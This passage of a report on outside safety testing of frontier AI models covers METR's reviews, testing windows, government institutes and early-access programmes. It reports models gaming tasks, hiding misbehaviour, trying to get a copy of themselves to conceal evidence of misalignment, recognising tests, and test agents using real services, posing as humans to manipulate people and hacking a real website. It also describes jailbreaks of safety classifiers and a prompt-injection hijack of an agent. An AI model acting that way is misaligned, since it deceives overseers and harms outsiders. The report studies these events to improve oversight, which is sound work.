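| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure |

Each method has a flaw. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model's ability. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

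METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. Those are reasonable grounds, but much less independent than METR's own measurement would have been.

Other recent evaluations had similar trouble. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, completed by September, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member), and used its own tests only as a supplement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder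 to measure. As models become too capable for outside evaluators' tests, the evaluators have to reason from the developer's data, so their work becomes more like a methodology review.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that describe the dangers its models pose and argue how serious those dangers are. METR reviewed parts of two of these reports in 2026, both times examining whether Anthropic's models might automate research and development.

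Anthropic concluded in its February report that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. In its May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its own staff used the model. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating it completely, a possibility that Anthropic had missed in its overall argument.

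Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the launch, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR wrote a second version of its review to account for changes Anthropic was planning, but in that version *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

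METR's access differed between sections of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR had far more access for the section on automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, and interviews with staff.

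With this access, METR came to disagree with Anthropic on a substantive point. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how close the call was. Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Readers of only the public version would not have known how unsure the company was.

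METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the accompanying public assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR largely had enough access in this case, but the effect of such redactions on public accountability is a separate issue.

METR published these reviews too late for them to be a check on the release of the models they examined. Its review of the February report came out three months after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in that report. Its review of the August report's research section came out in November, nearly four months after the mid-July date the report covered. Anthropic may have heard METR's views sooner, and can use them for later models.

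### How long testers get

Developers often don't disclose how long outsiders had to test a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the public figures, quoting system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research and the blogger spot-checked it, so the details deserve some caution. The table uses these figures except in the last row, which comes from METR's own account. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and US CAISI is its American counterpart.

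| Model | Date | Tester | Testing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
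| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | US CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

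The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation. All the windows in the table are shorter. GPT-5 came closest. METR received the model's first checkpoint four weeks before launch, but the evaluation took three weeks. There is no clear sign that windows have lengthened since 2025. The table may not be representative, because many evaluations have no published duration, including METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

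A short testing period may leave the developer without an assessment. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before the launch, and a second on January 26. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model without one.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer windows take up developers' staff time and can interfere with release schedules. But longer windows would let evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and run them again. Evaluators who have only a few days mostly have to use tests they prepared for earlier models, and these tests are becoming inadequate for new models.

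### What a test of the final checkpoint misses

Even unlimited time to test the finished model would not address some problems. A tendency might appear during training and then become hidden, as Apollo Research fears, or a model might cause harm while staff are using it inside the company. In January 2025, METR argued that testing before public deployment is not an adequate framework for managing risk, because models can be dangerous before they are deployed publicly.

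GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the first problem. METR and OpenAI had seen the model cheat and conceal its misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI had noticed and reported these faults, it would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. There were already hints of this in some of the incidents OpenAI reported, in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

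A final checkpoint may behave well because training removed the bad behaviour or because it taught the model to evade the monitors. METR considers it impossible to tell which with a traditional pre-release evaluation, because distinguishing the two would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The danger from internal use depends on the safeguards around the model as well as on the model itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it difficult to judge whether internal safeguards are sufficient. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees, given such access, had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR described a similar three-week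 exercise at OpenAI, in which one of its staff and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several more. Testing the models alone would not have revealed these vulnerabilities, because they were in the monitoring.

The objection is less serious for misuse by the public, because testing the final checkpoint and its safeguards is the right way to find out whether a customer could get help with a weapon.

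The second premise is therefore true for some harms but not others. Outsiders usually have enough access and time to find misuse risks that appear within a week or two of testing a finished model, but they usually lack the time to develop new tests for a new kind of model. They also cannot rule out problems that training has hidden unless they can examine training records and internal systems.

### Models that recognise a test

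A safety test is informative only if a dangerous model would do worse on it than a safe one. A dangerous model that detects it is being tested could get the same result as a safe one by behaving well until the test is over. It could also do so by sandbagging, which means hiding an ability that could lead the developer to restrict it.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by indicating to the model that high scores might lead the developer to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. The model still scored 99.6% or higher on all three relevant tests. However, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none from a comparison condition. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to answer honestly,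 so the scores are some evidence against sandbagging, but weaker evidence than they appear.

This was also METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more. It recommended that Anthropic investigate test awareness in more depth.

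Reading the model's reasoning is one of the best defences, since a model may write down its suspicions, but it works only if the model has not learned to leave them out. METR credits OpenAI with not training its models against their written reasoning, which would push them to conceal their intentions. An evaluator who has only the finished model must rely on the developer's word that no such training took place.

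### OpenAI's guidance on sound evaluations

In May 2026 OpenAI published guidance for outside evaluators, the same playbook that discusses Apollo Research's result. It starts from the idea that a score depends on the model, how much computing the evaluator allows, and the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, tracks its work and lets it retry failed steps.

OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to choose their set-up according to the claim they are testing:

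- To find out what a model can do, they should use the strongest harness and the largest budget that a capable user might reasonably have.
- To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one harness or a fixed set.
- To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could manage.

When UK AISI raised the budget in a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a result as a lower bound on the model's ability. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, because a model that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous if an attacker can afford many attempts.

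Evaluators should then look for anything that could have distorted the score. A score may be too high because the model cheated, had seen the answers in training, or could look them up. It may be too low because the model refused, underperformed on purpose, or was given a faulty task. These checks can change a result considerably. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six after human reviewers excluded the successes that came from cheating.

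This is good advice, and METR largely follows it in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol by showing how the estimate changes with the treatment of cheating. But the example also shows that an evaluator can report everything clearly and still not have an answer. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, where a model's awareness of being tested undermines the results most.

The guidance also places more demands on evaluators than on OpenAI. The company promises to advise evaluators on getting the best performance from its models and to give them access to the models' reasoning where they need it, but it sets no minimum testing time. An evaluator with a week may have to choose between trying several harnesses, increasing the budget until performance levels off, and reading samples for signs of cheating.

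### When models acted outside the test environment

Testing can itself cause harm. To measure hacking ability realistically, evaluators switch off some of a model's safeguards and give it something to attack. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) described how models went beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two outside organisations that summer.

UK AISI set up simulated computer networks for AI agents to break into. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, but did not explicitly tell them how they could and could not use that access. It later identified 19 events in which agents exceeded the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services while looking for a way into the simulated networks. The others involved another company's models. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that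 some of the agents invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual activity three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

At Irregular, the cause was a configuration error. The company told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access. In one test, the made-up name of the target happened to match a real web address. The model broke into the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data, but was still investigating.

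Having developers do all the testing themselves would not avoid this danger. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, note that agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies from supposedly secure internal environments. But every outside group that tests a model with lowered safeguards has to build and monitor its own environment, which adds another place where a mistake could happen.

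After the incidents, Irregular paused the evaluations and began work on a guide to running such tests securely. OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside testing, including when to allow internet access or lowered safeguards and how evaluators should monitor and stop a test. Stricter isolation would make tests safer for everyone else but less like a real attack, and UK AISI had connected its agents to the internet to make its tests realistic.

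## Testing by government institutes

The best-known government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. Both test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers, and neither can demand access to a model or block its release. They differ from groups like METR mainly in their funding and their access to secret information.

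### What a government can add

A company cannot easily check whether its model gives away nuclear weapons secrets, because its staff are not supposed to know them. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes how the company dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile. The agency first assessed Anthropic's models. The two then built a classifier that labels conversations on nuclear topics as concerning or benign, and Anthropic deployed it on real conversations with Claude.

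The classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, but most of the conversations it flags could still be harmless if concerning ones are rare. Suppose that one in every 1,000 conversations on nuclear topics was concerning, and that the classifier labeled 96% of each kind correctly. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 960 concerning ones and about 40,000 harmless ones. A tool like this can pick out conversations for closer review, but it would be a poor basis for banning people. Anthropic uses it as part of a broader system for identifying misuse.

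Government testers also know how real attackers work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits them with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how).

Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither depends on developers' fees. Bloomberg calls AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). This funding lets AISI follow trends across many companies' models. For example, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on its tests of self-replication, the ability to copy themselves, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

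### How an arrangement works

First, the developer and the institute sign an agreement. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said the institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British partner.

The developer then provides one or more versions of a model. For GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, each institute received a checkpoint representative of the launch version and another that refused fewer requests, according to OpenAI's system card. The testers run their own tests and report privately to the developer, which decides what to fix and may send a new version for another round. Afterward, the institute, the developer or both may publish a summary.

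The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for this work: to help developers strengthen their systems and to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks. The work can still serve the second purpose if a developer ignores a danger, because officials can prepare for it.

The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarised the findings in each area, and the institutes published a longer technical report. Readers could therefore learn the government testers' findings without relying on OpenAI's account.

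### Attacks and repairs in 2025

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described what the institutes had found in their systems. These accounts are unusually specific about what changed.

In May 2025, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for dangerous conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that AISI could attack the others separately. AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past the safeguards for a wide range of forbidden requests.

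AISI would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. The teams met about once a week while OpenAI prepared and launched ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained its classifiers. Some faults in the product's configuration let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation, and AISI could find these only by testing the whole product.

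By the end, a universal jailbreak against the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had disabled account bans for AISI, but a real attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

OpenAI does not give the success rate of attacks before and after the changes, so it is hard to say how much stronger the safeguards became. The trends report from the AI Security Institute (AISI) offers one measure of how much safeguards can improve. It compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. Safeguards can evidently improve a lot in a short time, though the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came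 from AISI's work. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

CAISI instead tested the security of ChatGPT Agent itself. Its team used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. It found two ordinary software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent through hidden instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

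CAISI's discovery is better evidence than most of the red teaming campaigns that outsiders notice what staff miss. OpenAI had already tested and launched the product, so its staff and earlier testers had evidently missed the attack or failed to fix it. But the discovery is weaker evidence for feedback before release, because CAISI found the flaws after launch, when users had already been exposed to them.

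Before deploying Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic let both institutes test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that detect jailbreaks. Testers could get past an early version simply by adding a note that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed the content. Testers also hid forbidden requests in ciphers or broke harmful text into pieces that looked innocent. One universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single fault.

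Anthropic attributes these results partly to the access it gave testers. They could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether each change to an attack brought it closer to succeeding. A group with only the finished product would have had to guess. The company says the institutes found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment but does not date each one, so it is unclear how many it fixed before a launch.

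### GPT-5.5 and the decision to launch

AISI tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability with narrow tasks that each required a particular skill, and with an attack on a simulated corporate network. The attack required 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI's system card reports the results.

| AISI's test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level tasks, success on a single attempt | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 52.4% ± 19.2 |
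| Expert-level tasks, at least one success in five attempts | 90.5% ± 12.9 | 71.4% ± 19.8 |
| Complete attack on the simulated corporate network | 1 of 10 attempts | No success |

The margins of error on the narrow tasks overlap, so those scores are only modest evidence of improvement. The network attack matters more because it required the model to chain many steps without help. AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company on its own once it had a way into the network. However, the simulation had no active defenders, and the model failed a separate exercise based on an industrial control system. Its performance was still rising at the largest amount of computation AISI allowed, so these results may underestimate its abilities.

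CAISI's findings were less worrying. Its experts found GPT-5.5 marginally better at hacking than GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model. CAISI also worked with other parts of the US government to examine whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security, and found no broad increase over the helpful-only version of GPT-5.

The most serious finding was a universal jailbreak, which AISI developed in six hours of expert work. It defeated the safeguards on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. But a configuration problem in the version it gave AISI to recheck kept AISI from verifying that the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model without that verification.

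OpenAI alone made the decision. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. Other outside testers had also attacked the safeguards, and the launch version blocked every verified serious jailbreak they found, which gave this conclusion some independent support. However, blocking known attacks does not rule out that AISI's experts could have built a new one in an afternoon.

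Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), a newsletter article, argued that no developer should be allowed to make this decision. It accepted that the new safeguards might be robust and that monitoring and account bans provide further protection, but objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. Testing has limited value if a government institute cannot verify a fix and the company is free to ignore the institute.

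The developer's staff know the whole system, including protections that a tester may have switched off. Nearly every model also has some vulnerability, so a rule that any jailbreak must delay a launch would stop nearly all launches. These are reasons to leave the decision with the developer rather than give testers an automatic veto, but they don't justify skipping the recheck. AISI had needed only six hours to find the original jailbreak, so sending it a working version and waiting for an answer would probably have taken little time.

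A developer can also choose to delay a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model for several weeks to strengthen its protections. OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance, which put the model in the company's highest category of hacking risk. It then judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The delay shows that commercial pressure does not always prevail, but OpenAI made both judgments itself.

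### A secret framework in Washington

CAISI's position became less secure during 2026. In June, the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). This appeared to end the practice of publishing joint results, as with o1.

On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order on testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the process works:

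1. National security agencies build a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability and set a classified threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government systems, decides which models meet the threshold.
3. The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to "trusted partners", selected organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure.

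Thirty days would be longer than the three weeks METR had for GPT-5. But taking part is voluntary, and the order covers only hacking. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported in late June that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for government review, and that the White House was pressing Meta to do the same.

The administration finished the framework by its early August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but did not publish it. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy. CBS News (2026) found on September 10 that the framework was still not public.

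The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but in November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Companies can therefore join a US testing framework that the public cannot read.

Control over CAISI has also moved towards the White House. By October the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House. The commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

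In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the U.S. centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), based on the same Associated Press investigation, added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

### The dispute over who tests first

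In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and gave as a second reason that "they're American companies."

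Anthropic appeared to comply. According to Transformer, AISI had been among the few organisations outside the US with access to the company's Mythos model in April. But Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which at first went only to selected US organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as quickly as possible.

The case for testing in the United States first is reasonable. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed those flaws, and each new group with access adds to the risk of a leak. The request would have done little harm if American testing took a few days and AISI still had time to test the model before the launch.

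A long delay in testing would be much more harmful. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that an institute that tests after release can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. AISI's work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 was useful largely because it started early. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* had made the same case, describing the institute's purpose as understanding AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

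The administration reversed the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story of October 12 based on the Telegraph's coverage, reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. AISI's access still depends on developers' willingness to share their models and, as became clear in September, on another government's consent.

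### A compulsory review in China

China's government has more power over releases. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, developers have had to complete these steps before opening a chatbot to the public.

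The Chinese measures also require providers to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, sex, age and other characteristics, so they cover bias, which AISI has dropped. But they also require content to uphold "core socialist values", which a system can do by suppressing some political opinions, so a government that can stop harmful releases can also use that power to censor.

### Objections to relying on governments

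Secrecy makes government testing hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the American standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Governments can fairly reply that publishing a test could show attackers what to try and developers what to train for. But they could keep a test secret and still let someone other than its author check it.

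The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the checking. These centres already do classified work and take no money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Using the centres would add time and cost, though they already have the secure buildings and technical staff.

Secrecy also leaves the public dependent on developers to learn what government testers find. To its credit, OpenAI reported AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5. A company with more to hide could describe the same finding vaguely, and an institute that cannot publish could not correct the description.

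The institutes are not looking for bias. When the British government renamed AISI in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", it said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) notes that AISI had previously worked on such questions, including whether AI could reinforce social biases in transport or emergency services, and had invited grant applications on them. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, warned that a whole range of harms might now go unaddressed.

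When the government announced the change, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that the institute had focused on security from the start. Specialisation is defensible, since an institute with a few days to test a model cannot examine everything, and its secret knowledge is of little use for finding stereotypes. The defence would be stronger if another public body had taken over the work on bias, but Meyer asked the government who would do it and had received no answer by publication. The government tests that OpenAI describes for GPT-5.5 dealt with biology and hacking, so they could not have shown whether the model treated groups of people differently.

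Political pressure is harder to assess from outside. Staff who report to the White House might hesitate to produce a finding that embarrasses a favoured company or contradicts the president. But being closer to the president's advisers could help a small office with no legal powers get its warnings heard. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, arguing that no state can match its expertise, resources and access. OpenAI has an interest in this outcome because it would prefer one national system to many state laws.

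A second government's institute offers some protection against political pressure on the first, because it can reach and publish its own conclusion. That protection depends on how much access the second institute has, so the September request mattered even though it lasted less than a month.

Governments also buy AI. On the day it renamed AISI, the British government announced that it would explore using Anthropic's models in public services, and in April 2026 Transformer noted reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos. Later that year, the NSA's director became responsible for deciding which models need early government review. A government that wants to use a model itself has a reason to want it released quickly, whatever its testers find, but also a strong reason to want it to be secure. These interests may favour careful tests for hacking and weapons risks, but they give officials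 little reason to look for harms that fall mainly on other people.

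## Early access for academics, customers and rival developers

A developer gives early access by letting chosen outsiders use a system before others can and asking for their feedback. It may want researchers to study the system's risks, or customers to show where the product fails at real work. It may also want to give defenders, such as companies that maintain important software, time to prepare before attackers have similar tools.

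One programme can mix these purposes, which makes its results hard to interpret. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses before release. A bank that tries a model on its spreadsheets will probably notice wrong figures, but it has little reason to check how the model treats people who will never be its customers. The number of partners is therefore weak evidence of how thoroughly anyone looked for harm.

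### OpenAI's university partners for GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but published only a small version because it was worried about misuse. It released three larger versions over the next nine months. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) calls this staged release, in which a developer uses the time between releases to watch for misuse and study possible harms.

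By August, four research institutions had access to the full, still-unreleased model. Cornell University studied how readily people believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still detect text from fine-tuned versions of the model.

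*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the project, includes the partnership terms. Partners had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit manuscripts 30 days before publication. OpenAI could withhold approval only on safety grounds, so it could not block a paper just for being embarrassing. However, partners accepted unlimited liability, a risk that a small institution might have been unable to take.

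Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material and showed that it could produce propaganda for each ideology. Cornell's researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of the model. The medium version scored 6.07 out of 10, the next larger version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model, which it did in November.

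The partners gave OpenAI evidence and, as MIT Technology Review observed, put numbers on threats that had only been speculative. In August OpenAI had said that a partner's finding could change its plans, but it kept to them, so nobody knows how bad a finding would have had to be to stop the release. Comparing each version with the last one published can also miss a large increase that builds up through several small ones.

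The work on bias had less visible influence. When OpenAI announced the full model, it described only its own checks for gender, racial and religious bias, said they were not comprehensive, and called for common standards.

The partners had more than two months with the full model, far longer than most evaluators get now. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, sometimes years.

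### What researchers can get now

In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply for access to its next models. They could build new tests for dangerous abilities, or controlled demonstrations of how a model might cause serious harm. OpenAI encouraged them to focus on abilities that widely used models did not yet have. Applications closed on January 10, 2025.

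OpenAI said the programme did not replace its formal safety testing or red teaming. The programme was meant mainly to produce research, such as a test that anyone could run on later models. Such research could be more valuable in the long run than another opinion on a single model, but it does less to protect that model's first users.

Some newer programmes offer fewer restrictions rather than earlier access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October 2026, which let qualified security professionals use the company's most capable models with fewer of the filters that block hacking requests. Researchers who study attacks may learn more from a current model with fewer filters than from a new one that refuses to help, but their findings come too late to affect the release of a model already on sale.

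### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave the model to organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could repair their systems first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations received access.

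Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic asked partners to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants from over 15 countries. They had to meet security requirements, and many worked in sectors that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. The Financial Times reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency and NATO had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

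Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) reported that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for millions of websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using Claude Opus 4.6.

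Progress was much slower for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic has been scanning these projects itself. The figures that Anthropic (2026) published on November 2 cover all its Claude models and leave out flaws in partners' own code:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
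| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched only about 12% of the reported flaws, although Anthropic may not know about every patch. Finding flaws had become easier than checking and repairing them. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

The figures have also drawn criticism. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger showed 202. Garrity works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can compare the published numbers.

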